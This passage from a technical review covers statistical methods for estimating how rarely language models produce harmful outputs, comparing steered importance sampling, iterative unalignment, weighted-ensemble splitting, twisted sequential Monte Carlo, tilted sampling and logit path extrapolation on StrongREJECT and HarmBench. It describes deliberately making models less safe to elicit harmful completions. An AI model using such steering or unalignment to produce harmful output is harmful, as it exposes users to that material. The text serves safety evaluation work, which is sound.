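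### Steered variants as proposals

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by shifting the target model's internal activations as it generates, which makes it less safe without any retraining. One setting controls the strength of the shift. A stronger shift produces more hits but also moves the model further from the target, so both q and C tend to rise. Two other settings keep the proposal close to the target:

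- **Mixing:** at every token, the proposal averages the steered model's probabilities with the target's, and the target gets a share α. The factor for any one token then can't exceed 1/α.
- **Switching:** the steered model writes the first t tokens and the target model writes the rest. Every factor after token t is exactly 1, so the weight is a product of only t factors, however long the output.

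Switching to the original model after the first few tokens is the more direct remedy for long outputs. It should work best when the opening largely decides the outcome, for example whether a model declines a request or starts to comply. Mixing the two models' probabilities at each token gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to, because the per-token limits on the weight multiply. With α = 0.5, the limit after 20 tokens is about a million.

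To choose the settings, they use the cross-entropy method, which picks the member of a family of proposals with the smallest divergence D from the ideal. This amounts to finding the setting that gives the highest average log probability to the hits the target would produce. Since nobody can sample those hits directly, the method estimates the average from other samples:

1. Generate outputs with randomly chosen settings and keep the hits.
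2. Weight each hit by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the random mixture of settings.
3. For each candidate setting, average the log probabilities it gives to these hits, using the weights.
4. Pick the setting with the highest average.

Step 3 takes one pass of the model over each existing output and needs no new samples. Angell and colleagues ran the search on 10% of the queries and used the setting it selected for all of them. For every model, the chosen proposal had a lower squared error than steering at various other strengths.

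The pooled formula biases the search toward settings that suit the queries where importance sampling is least needed, a drawback the paper does not discuss. The formula adds up weighted hits across queries, and each query's total is proportional to its elicitation probability, so a query at 0.1 counts 1,000 times as much as one at 10⁻⁴. Dividing each query's total by its estimated probability would correct this.

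### How the steered estimates compared with plain sampling

The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT queries and the five models from the repeated-sampling experiment described at the start. For each query, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from the proposal and compared the resulting estimate with a reference estimate from 10,000 outputs from plain sampling. Most estimates agreed closely with the reference for all five models, and importance sampling approached the reference with fewer samples than plain sampling. They report that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The worked example with C = 100 also gives a 20-fold reduction at that probability.

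A second test covered two behaviors that are unwanted but not dangerous, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). It used 20 harmless but leading queries for each behavior and two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every output from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an output counted as a hit if it scored at least 50 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination in these tests. The formula for the relative error predicts this, since the saving for a given q and C is proportional to 1/p.

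The evidence is weak for probabilities near 10⁻⁴, and there is none for smaller ones. At 10⁻⁴, a reference estimate from 10,000 outputs is based on about one hit, so agreement with it can show at most that another estimate has the right order of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues also excluded every query whose reference estimate was zero. Going by the repeated-sampling results, this removes about 82% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4. It also biases the comparison. If a query's true probability is 10⁻⁵, its 10,000 plain outputs include a hit only about one time in ten, and the reference estimate is then at least ten times too high. Such queries enter the comparison only when the reference is too high, so an accurate importance-sampling estimate will look too low. The comparison also leaves out some importance-sampling estimates that are almost certainly too high, such as 10⁻³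 for a query with no hits in 10,000 plain outputs.

The smallest published values are therefore unchecked. For one query on Phi-4, the estimate is 5.0 × 10⁻¹². By the 3/n rule, ruling out higher rates would take about 6 × 10¹¹ outputs sampled directly from the target model, none of them hits. The estimate could be right, or it may be too low because the few hundred samples behind it contained only hits that the target almost never produces and none of its more common ones. Importance sampling can also still give an estimate of zero, as it did for the same query on Qwen2.5-7B.

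### Iterative unalignment, and tests down to one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* deals with much rarer behavior. The cross-entropy method learns from hits, and at 10⁻⁸ there are none unless the starting family of proposals already makes them common. The researchers tried a classical version of the method on the small model GPT-2, with 300 rounds of 128 outputs. A token with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴ became only 1.6 times more common. For a token at 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, two narrower families of proposals produced no hits in 45,056 and 98,304 training outputs, respectively.

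Iterative unalignment trains a modified copy of the target as the proposal. It trains the copy on a smooth signal instead of hits, such as the model's log probability for a particular word, that tends to rise as the behavior becomes more likely. The judge still decides what counts as a hit in the final estimate. To keep the importance weights from spreading, the method penalizes the copy for moving its next-token probabilities away from the target's. If the penalty is too weak, the copy settles on a few easy ways of producing the behavior and the estimates come out far too low, while too strong a penalty keeps hits rare. The method therefore adjusts the penalty during training based on the effective sample size. Once 10% of the outputs are hits, it aims for an effective sample size of a tenth of the number of hits, equivalent to C = 9. After training, it freezes the copy and draws fresh samples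 for the estimate.

The tests used harmless behavior with probabilities that the researchers could establish independently. In most tests, the behavior was producing a rare token in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. At each step, the target model's probabilities give the exact chance that this token comes next. Adding up those chances along an ordinary output, until the token first appears, gives an unbiased estimate of p, even if the token never appears in that output. About a million outputs gave reference estimates with errors near 1% at probabilities of a few in a billion. This works because the judge only looks for a token, and no similar shortcut exists for a judge that reads the whole output for harm.

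The comparison measures how many samples each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needs about 3/p samples, as in the 3/n rule. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small.

| Behavior | p | Plain outputs | Proposal samples | Cost compared with plain sampling, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 50-token output (average of ten) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times cheaper |
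| Three tokens in a set order, 10-token output | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times cheaper |
| Three tokens in any order, 10-token output | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times cheaper |
| Three tokens in any order, 10-token output | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,927 | 384 | 11 times more expensive |

In the first row, the estimate took about 37 minutes of computing on one graphics processor, compared with more than 24 days for plain sampling. Training took nearly half of that time. It takes the same number of steps whatever the probability, and each behavior needs its own proposal, so the method needs more computing than plain sampling when hits are not very rare. In the three-token tests, the two methods needed the same amount of computing at a probability of around 4 × 10⁻⁵.

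Behavior that can happen in more ways is harder to estimate. The any-order test needed more samples than the set-order one even though its p was higher, because the proposal has to cover every order. The larger model also needed more samples. Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion parameters, needed 1,445 for rare tokens in 10-token outputs, while GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million, needed 349.

These results show that importance sampling can work at rates near one in a billion, but they come from small language models with outputs of at most 50 tokens and a suitable training signal. Angell and colleagues tested larger models on realistic harm, but their reference estimates can't resolve rates below 10⁻⁴. Neither study checks estimates of judged harm at rates of one in a million.

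### Why a small estimated error is not a reason to stop

With plain sampling, the evaluator can tell when there is too little data because there are few hits. Importance sampling can produce a hundred hits and a small estimated error even when the estimate is badly wrong. The table shows this for the worked example with heavy and light hits, where the true p is 10⁻⁴ and each run has 500 samples.

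| Heavy hits in the run | Share of runs | Estimate of p | Relative error estimated from the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% |
| 1 | 36% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 92% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 68% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ or more | 56% or less |

Suppose the evaluator checks at 500 samples and stops if the estimated error is below 10%. The runs that stop are exactly the 45% with no heavy hits, and all of them underestimate p by a factor of ten. The runs closest to the true value have the largest estimated errors. Checking the effective sample size does not help, because it is about 100 in the runs without heavy hits and 1.2 in the runs with one.

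Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general result about this problem. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably be below it, whatever the target, the proposal or the quantity being estimated. The theorem matters mainly in principle, because the sample size in their proof is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, but they also show the problem at realistic sizes. In their example, the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin, the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the quantity being estimated is known to equal 1. With 1,000 samples, the highest number of heads is typically about 65, and outcomes with up to 65 heads contribute only 16% of the answer. A typical run therefore gives an estimate near 0.16 with an apparent standard error of about 0.06.

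Comparisons between methods can go wrong in the same way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes a token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰ for which the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. This token still showed the largest improvement over plain sampling in squared error, because an estimate that is too low can have a relative error of at most 100%, while plain sampling's occasional hit at that rarity gives a huge overestimate.

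Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different check, which takes the largest weight as a share of the sum of all weights and averages that share over repeated runs. They propose going ahead only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. For the weights of the hits in the example, the share is only 0.01 in a run with no heavy hits, but it averages about 0.42 over many runs, which exposes the problem. The repetition is therefore essential, although it requires more samples. The check can still fail, as they acknowledge, if the important outputs are so rare under the proposal that no run contains one.

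The confidence sequences described earlier don't solve this on their own, because they need a known upper limit on each observation. A hit in plain sampling counts as 1, but a weight may be far larger than any seen so far. The evaluator can create a limit by drawing each whole output from the target with probability α and from the modified model otherwise, and using this mixture as Q. No weight can then exceed 1/α, and the variance is never worse than that of plain sampling with αn outputs. (Mixing token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, does not give such a tight limit.)

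Importance sampling can estimate p much better than plain sampling, but it can't give a much better upper bound without assumptions about how well the proposal covers the target's hits. If a kind of hit has not appeared in n samples from the mixture, the evaluator can only conclude that its probability is below about 3/(αn), which is looser than the 3/n of plain sampling. With 500 samples, 3/n is 0.6%, so the upper bound can't be much lower than that, even if the estimate of p is 5 × 10⁻¹².

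The safest procedure is to use a pilot run to choose the proposal and the sample size, then draw fresh samples and report the estimate whatever its apparent error. If the result looks too uncertain, the evaluator can add a batch of a size fixed in advance, but should not discard the first batch or stop as soon as the estimate looks stable.

### The access an evaluator needs

To compute a weight, the evaluator needs the probability of every token in the output under both models. Because the target model did not write the output, the evaluator must be able to give the target text from another model and read off the probabilities. A service that returns only text, or that reports probabilities only for tokens its model sampled, is not enough. The scoring adds little time. In the iterative unalignment tests, a weighted sample took 10% to 14% longer than a plain one.

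The target's probabilities must match those used in deployment, including the temperature (a setting that makes sampling more or less random) and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. If a hit sampled from the proposal contains a token that the deployed system excludes, the target's probability for that output is zero, so the hit gets zero weight. An evaluator who computes weights from the model's unadjusted probabilities estimates the hit rate of a different system.

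Both methods also need the target model's weights to build the proposal. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might only require supplying the beginning of a reply and reading the next-token probabilities. Until then, only developers, evaluators they give access to the weights, and anyone studying a model with downloadable weights can use this kind of importance sampling.

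## Reaching a rare output through intermediate steps

Importance sampling makes hits common by changing the model that writes the outputs. An evaluator can also keep the target model and break the rare event into a sequence of more likely steps. For example, a model that usually declines a request has to start complying, then keep going, then write something the judge marks as a hit. Each step may be unlikely without being very rare, so the evaluator can estimate its probability from a modest number of samples.

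### The product rule

Suppose every hit passes through five stages, the last being the hit itself, and one sample in ten gets from each stage to the next. The elicitation probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. In general,

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(hit, given the stage before it)

With 1,000 samples at each stage, about 100 pass, so each factor has a relative error of 9.5%. The squared errors add up, so the product of the five factors has a relative error of about 21% after 5,000 samples in total. Plain sampling needs about 2.2 million outputs for the same error, and 5,000 plain outputs contain no hits 95% of the time.

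Using several stages matters more than the exact number. The table gives the total samples needed for a 10% error at p = 10⁻⁵, with equal steps.

| Stages | Chance of passing each stage | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 126,000 |
| 5 | 10% | 22,500 |
| 7 | 19% | 20,500 |
| 10 | 32% | 21,600 |
| 20 | 56% | 31,100 |

These figures assume that every hit passes through every stage and that the evaluator has independent samples that have already passed the earlier stages. Getting those samples is the difficult part. Eshra and colleagues apply the product rule to synthetic queries, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies it to a model's internal activations. For a single fixed query, the most direct approach is splitting, which copies the partial outputs that have got furthest.

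### Splitting during generation

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a splitting method that physicists introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. It starts with N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N, and pauses at several checkpoints during generation:

1. The target model extends every partial output to the next checkpoint. The weights don't change.
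2. The method sorts the partial outputs into groups that should differ in their chance of ending as a hit.
3. It gives each group about the same number of places, whatever the group's total weight.
4. It fills each group's places by drawing from its members with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Some partial outputs get several copies and others disappear.
5. It divides the group's total weight equally among the copies.

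After the last stretch of text, the estimate of p is the total weight of the outputs that the judge marks as hits.

For example, suppose 1% of outputs to a query have a promising opening, 10% of those turn alarming, 1% of the alarming ones end as hits, and no other output ever does. Then p = 10⁻⁵, and 1,000 plain outputs have a 99% chance of containing no hits. With splitting, about 10 of 1,000 partial outputs are promising at the first checkpoint. They get 500 places, each with a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. By the second checkpoint, about 50 of the 500 have turned alarming. There are now three groups, so the alarming outputs get 333 places, each with a weight of 0.000003. About three of these end as hits, and their weights add up to roughly 10⁻⁵. The relative error is about 67%, and plain sampling would need some 220,000 outputs to match it.

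### Why any grouping gives an unbiased estimate

Take a partial output with weight w in a group with total weight W, and let the group have m places. Each place goes to this partial output with probability w/W and carries a weight of W/m. The expected weight of its copies is therefore

m × (w/W) × (W/m) = w

so copying and dropping leave the expected weight unchanged. Between checkpoints the target model writes the text with its own probabilities. The expected weight that ends in hits is therefore p from start to finish, for any number of partial outputs.

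The groups and the number of places cancel out of this calculation. Liu and colleagues prove that both can depend on anything observed so far, as long as every occupied group keeps at least one place. The evaluator can change the grouping rule between checkpoints.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in nearly every run. Suppose that in the example, one bland output in 100,000 also ends as a hit, which doubles p to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. After the second checkpoint, the 333 bland outputs each have a weight of about 0.003. In 299 of 300 runs, none of them ends as a hit, and the estimate averages half the true value. In the remaining run, one hit raises the estimate to 150 times the true value.

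### Why the grouping decides the error

Some of the error comes from the text the model has yet to write, since a heavily weighted partial output may or may not end as a hit. The rest comes from the copying step, where the draw may drop the few members of a group that are most likely to end as hits. Liu and colleagues show that a group's copying error is proportional to the variance of its members' chances of ending as a hit, so this step adds no error when those chances are equal.

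The grouping signal therefore only has to separate partial outputs whose chances of a hit differ; it doesn't have to predict those chances. A signal that fails to separate them makes the estimate worse. Suppose a rule splits the partial outputs into groups holding 90% and 10% of the weight, and the chances of a hit have the same range in both groups. Giving each group half the samples then raises the variance contributed by that checkpoint by 64%, because half the samples represent only a tenth of the probability.

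Using more groups can also increase the variance. If an evaluator doubles the number of groups and still divides the places equally among them, the variance at that checkpoint falls only if the finer grouping cuts the weighted variation within groups by more than half. By Neyman's rule, the best number of places for a group is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its members' chances, but nobody knows those chances in advance.

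One possible signal is the judge's score on the unfinished text, but it gives little information about the first few tokens, which rarely look harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore first cluster partial outputs with similar internal activations, then switch to the judge's score at a later checkpoint. Neither signal requires training. Using the activations requires access to the model's internals, while using the score requires only a model that can continue its own partial outputs.

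### The toxic-story test

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and counted a story as a hit if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. For one story opening, the reference estimate of the hit probability, based on 1,048,576 plain outputs, was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues used 14,336 samples per run for each method and reported results over 40 runs. The table also includes the importance sampler of Angell and colleagues and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which is explained below. The plain-sampling row and the savings for these two methods are calculated from the published figures.

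| Method | Final outputs that are hits | Runs with a zero estimate | Standard deviation across runs | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 0.001% | 84% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 77% | 2.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 97% | 5.9% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 0.1% | 91% | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
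| Importance sampling | 45% | 10.9% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 45% | 12.5% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |

The best grouping needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Every other method in the table was less efficient than plain sampling, although they all produced far more hits. Grouping by score alone produced the most hits, but its estimates varied more than those of plain sampling.

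The saving is so much smaller than in the example above because the activations only partly predict which stories will turn toxic. Even the saving of 2.2 may be flattering, since it belongs to the best of several settings and rests on the variance of a few dozen very uneven estimates. (The zero rates for the weighted ensemble are fractions of 34, such as 1/34 and 31/34, so those rows may not rest on 40 runs.)

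Liu and colleagues report errors of 1% to 4% for the settings that start from activations, but these errors compare the average of all runs with the reference. A single run with the best setting had a relative error of about 160%. The reference is based on about 13 hits, and its exact 95% interval runs from 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is too wide to distinguish an error of 1% from one of 30%.

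The effective sample size is misleading for the same methods. It was about 750 for the best setting, which would imply a relative error of 4%, but the formula treats the hits as independent, and hundreds of them may come from one lucky partial output. An evaluator who uses splitting therefore has to estimate the error by repeating the whole run many times. Liu and colleagues did this, so the table shows the spread.

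### The StrongREJECT test

A second test used Llama-3.1-8B on queries from StrongREJECT, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The reference estimates came from 10,000 plain outputs. In the three categories below, the weighted ensemble's estimates differed from the reference by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the importance sampler.

| Category | Target model's own hit rate | Hit rate of the importance sampler | Hit rate of the weighted ensemble | Standard deviation, weighted ensemble | Standard deviation, plain sampling (calculated) |
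|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 2.90% | 0.52% | 0.50% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.33% | 0.76% | 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.61% | 0.07% | 0.16% |

In two of the three categories, the importance sampler produced hits less often than the target model. A proposal is meant to make hits more common, so this one is very unlikely to have been well tuned for these queries. Angell and colleagues, who tuned theirs for each model, reported a 10- to 20-fold saving on the same benchmark. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better when both work properly.

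The comparison also omits plain sampling with the same 1,024 samples. By the binomial formula, plain sampling would have been about as precise as the weighted ensemble for disinformation and more precise for hate and harassment. The weighted ensemble was clearly better only for illegal goods, the rarest category. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is also uncertain by about a third. Evaluators do not need splitting for rates above 1%.

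### Reusing samples when the definition changes

Evaluators often revise what counts as harmful after collecting the outputs. With splitting, they can apply the new definition to the same outputs and add up the weights again. The estimate remains unbiased because the target model generated all the text and the weights don't depend on the judge's final verdict.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a second story opening by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the reference estimate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

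| Method | Estimate at the original threshold | Estimate at the lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Importance sampling | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The two methods that rely on a proposal gave estimates about 60% too low. A proposal tuned to the old hits rarely produces the newly included ones, and the ideal proposal for the old definition never does. Drawing some whole outputs from the target model, as described in the previous section, can protect importance sampling against this because every kind of output can then be sampled. Splitting is less vulnerable because it remains correct on average for any definition, but its error grows if its groups don't separate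 the partial outputs that lead to a new kind of hit.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

The weighted ensemble sorts partial outputs into groups, while an older method gives each partial output a number. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend many weighted samples step by step, copying or dropping them along the way. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) applied a version to language models in which a learned function, the twist, guides the copying.

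The ideal twist of a partial output is the probability that it becomes a hit if the target model writes the rest. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) defines it more generally as the expected final weight when the target model generates the remaining steps. At each checkpoint, the method multiplies a partial output's weight by its new twist divided by its old one, then copies partial outputs in proportion to the resulting weights. At the last step, it replaces the twist with the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise.

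Along any finished output, the twists cancel:

twist₁ × (twist₂ / twist₁) × … × (verdict / last twist) = verdict

The estimate of p is the product of the average weights at the checkpoints, where the product rule would use pass rates. The twists cancel, so any positive twist gives an unbiased estimate, and a poor one only increases the variance.

This makes a learned predictor much safer to use than it would be on its own. *Foresight* (2026), which studies rare events in simulated physical systems, compares two uses of a classifier that predicts whether a state leads to the event. Reading the probability directly off the classifier gives no error bar, and the answer is biased if the classifier is miscalibrated. Using the classifier as a twist avoids both problems. The twist also only needs to be correct up to a constant factor.

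The twist can guide the writing as well as the copying. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a proposal that multiplies the target's probability for each next token by the twist. Each token takes one pass through the target model and one through the twist, and the weights must also correct for the changed writing. With the ideal twist, this proposal would write only hits, in the proportions the target produces them, and the variance would be zero. If the twist guides only the copying, some variance remains even with the ideal twist, because the target model still writes the text at random.

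Learning the twist is the hard part, because it has to be learned from hits. In *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) found that this becomes difficult when the wanted outputs are unlikely under the base model, because training then provides almost no useful signal. They repeatedly train the base model on its own improved outputs until the wanted ones are less rare. An untrained or poorly trained twist can do very badly. In the StrongREJECT test for illegal goods, twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no hits in five runs of 1,024 samples, whereas five such runs of plain sampling would all find none only about three times in a million.

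Multilevel methods also address the shortage of hits. They replace the judge's yes or no with a score and raise the threshold in steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes an adaptive form, which picks each new threshold from the scores of the current samples so that a reasonable share always passes. It discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest and estimates the factor for that level from the share that passed. In August 2026, four of the five researchers behind the weighted ensemble paper combined adaptive levels with twisted sequential Monte Carlo. This combination can start learning a twist from samples at an easy threshold, before any true hits exist. It still has to learn a proposal, a step the same researchers later aimed to avoid with the weighted ensemble.

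After copying, a multilevel method has many identical samples and must vary them without leaving the current level. For finished text, the natural way to do this is to cut an output at some point and have the model write a new ending.

### Sampling from a score-tilted distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use this kind of rewriting to sample whole outputs with unusual scores. They define a tilted version of the target model in which the probability of each output y is

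P(y) × e^(b × score(y)) / Z(b)

where b sets the strength of the tilt and Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to one. At b = 1, an output that scores 8 points higher than another becomes about 3,000 times more common relative to it. With small steps in b, the tilted distributions form a chain from the target model's ordinary outputs to its rarest ones.

Nobody can sample from a tilted distribution directly, because Z(b) is unknown. Dorman and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of small random changes to one output:

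1. Cut the current output at a random position.
2. Let the target model write a new ending.
3. If the new score is higher, keep the new output. Otherwise keep it with probability e^(b × (new score − old score)), and go back to the old output if it fails.

When outputs have a fixed length and are cut at a uniformly random position, the target's probabilities cancel out of step 3 because the target wrote both endings. The evaluator therefore needs only text and scores. Dorman and colleagues note that the method can work through an ordinary interface to a proprietary model if the interface lets the model continue from the middle of its own earlier output.

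The last step recovers the probabilities under the target model. Each set of tilted samples gives the relative frequency of different scores, up to the unknown Z(b). Where neighboring sets overlap, they must give the same probabilities under the target model, which fixes the ratio between their Z values. Z is 1 for a set of ordinary outputs, so these ratios determine the other Z values. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, an estimator from computational chemistry, solves for all the Z values at once.

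The test used TinyStories-8M with a single story opening and outputs of 100 tokens. One score was a standard readability index, which is higher for text that is harder to read and so less suitable for a model that writes for children. The other was the log probability of the whole output. For each score, the researchers ran the chains through ten tilts in each direction and added 200,000 plain outputs. They compared the results with those from about 4.2 million plain outputs, which used the same number of generated tokens, around 4 × 10⁸.

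The chains produced samples at scores where plain sampling produced none. They gave probability estimates for outputs orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could detect, and in the tails their confidence intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from plain sampling.

Those intervals are probably too narrow, because successive outputs in a chain share most of their text and a chain may take a long time to reach every kind of rare output. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each run and any tilt whose parallel chains disagreed too much. They then compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from the first half. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by almost as much as the estimates themselves. The changes were often as large as the half-width of the confidence interval, so the chains had not settled. They conclude that the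 tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude and that longer chains would help more than additional ones.

A tilted chain also favors any text that scores highly, even when the score is misleading. Many of the hardest-to-read outputs were stories in which one syllable repeats dozens of times. The readability index counts characters per word, so one very long word produces a very high score, and the model gave these outputs surprisingly high probabilities. With a harm classifier as the score, a chain could likewise produce mostly harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags as harmful. The estimate would still be correct for the judge's definition of a hit, but the hits would not be the behavior the evaluator meant to measure.

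If a yes-or-no judge gives nearly every output a 0, the chain wanders at random because the scores don't show which changes bring it closer to a hit. Dorman and colleagues say that such rare properties need a smoothly varying stand-in that correlates with the property. The judge must also score every proposed output, about eight million per score in their experiment. This takes little computation with a readability formula but a great deal with a language model as the judge.

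### Extrapolating along a path of blended models

A chain can also run through a series of models. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure how often a query produces harmful output from blends of the target model and a less safe variant, and extrapolate to the target itself. They call the method logit path extrapolation. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At each token, the blend uses

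α × (target's logits) + (1 − α) × (variant's logits)

so α = 1 is the target model and α = 0 is the variant.

The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves toward the variant in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 outputs at each blend, until at least half of the outputs at a blend are hits. It then moves back toward the target, sampling 13 to 100 outputs at each blend, depending on the budget, and stops at the first blend without a hit. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the hit rate against α and takes the line's value at α = 1.

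Suppose the hit rate is 40% at α = 0.5 and halves with every step of 0.05, to about 1.25% at α = 0.75. Extending the line to the target then gives a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. With 100 outputs at each blend, the procedure takes about 800 outputs. The same number sampled directly from the target would most likely contain no hits.

### Why the line may be straight, and when it isn't

A straight line could arise if a single early token decides whether the model declines or complies. The log odds of complying, which are the logarithm of the chance of complying divided by the chance of declining, then change linearly with α because the logits do. When the chance of complying is small, its logarithm is almost equal to the log odds, so it also changes almost linearly. Near 100% the two differ and the line bends, which is consistent with Pernice and Aranguri's observation that the relationship holds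 only when the rate is not close to one. They fit the line only to blends with hit rates below 50%.

Real outputs depend on many tokens, so a straight line is not guaranteed. Suppose a query has two routes to a hit. One depends strongly on the difference between the models, and its probability falls from 40% at α = 0.5 by a factor of four per step, to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at the target. The other does not depend on that difference and produces a hit once in 10,000 outputs at every blend. The first route produces far more hits than the second at every blend in the fit, so the fit misses the second route and the estimate comes out about 250 times too low. Sampling more outputs at each blend would not reveal the error. As the number of samples grows, the other methods in this section approach the true p, but this one approaches the value on the line, even if that value is wrong.

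Noise also matters, because the evaluator extrapolates a long way from a few points. In the example with the rate of 1.25% at α = 0.75, that blend averages about one hit per 100 outputs, but it gives three or more about 13% of the time. Exactly three hits would raise the forecast for the target from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.2 × 10⁻³. The stopping rule also raises the forecast. With 100 outputs per blend, blends with a true rate below 1% enter the fit only if they happen to produce a hit, and their estimated rate is then at least 1%.

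### The test on Qwen 3 4B

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on the model Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. They drew 100,000 reference outputs per request and used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. They kept the requests with no hits in 100 outputs and divided them into those with at least one hit in 100,000 and those with none. They then tested how well each method could tell the two groups apart.

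They scored each method by the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a random query from the group with hits than to a random query from the other group, counting ties as half. Logit path extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs. It needed 28 times fewer with 10 outputs per blend for the search and 100 for the fit, and 20 times fewer with 100 for both.

This score measures how well a method ranks queries. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave it unchanged, so the test can't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri plot individual queries with their reference rates beside the fitted lines, but the 30-fold saving applies only to the ranking. Ranking is enough for an evaluator choosing which of 200 queries to sample more, but forecasting the highest elicitation probability in deployment requires the probabilities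 themselves.

The labels are also noisy. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 63% chance of producing at least one hit in 100,000 outputs, so the group it is assigned to depends on random sampling.

Logit path extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but only a basic version that drew every output from the unblended variant. The saving that Angell and colleagues report for a tuned proposal refers to agreement with reference probabilities, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 30-fold saving counts outputs, but each token from a blend takes a pass through both models, so the saving in computation is closer to 15-fold.

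Running both models also allows a check that Pernice and Aranguri did not report. Generating text from a blend already requires computing each token's probability under the target and under the blend, and an importance weight needs only those probabilities. An evaluator can therefore use each blend as a proposal and compute a weighted estimate from the same outputs. Blends near the target should give more even weights than the variant does, but fewer hits. If the weighted estimates from several blends agree with one another but not with the line, the line is more likely to be wrong.

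## Estimating over randomly drawn queries

In the last two sections, the query was fixed and the randomness came from the model's sampling. Some researchers instead draw the query at random and have the target model always pick its most probable next token. Each query then always gets the same output, so its elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and the average over queries is the share of queries that trigger the behavior. A hit in this setting is a drawn query whose output shows the behavior.

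Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the test that later work builds on. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Their eight query distributions draw every token independently from fixed frequencies: hexadecimal strings, capitalized names from code, Python tokens that end with a colon, Python tokens that start with "if", shouted text in capitals, English words, Spanish words, and a list of letters paired with words that begin with them. The behavior occurs when a particular target token gets the highest logit after the query.

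To get reference estimates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² queries (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They tested up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method got about 65,000 model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce a target token of probability 10⁻⁵ about 0.7 times on average, and one of probability 10⁻⁹ about 0.00007 times. The reference estimates are very accurate near 10⁻⁵, but those near 10⁻⁹ rest on about four occurrences of the token, so their relative error is about 50%.

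### Tilting the query distribution

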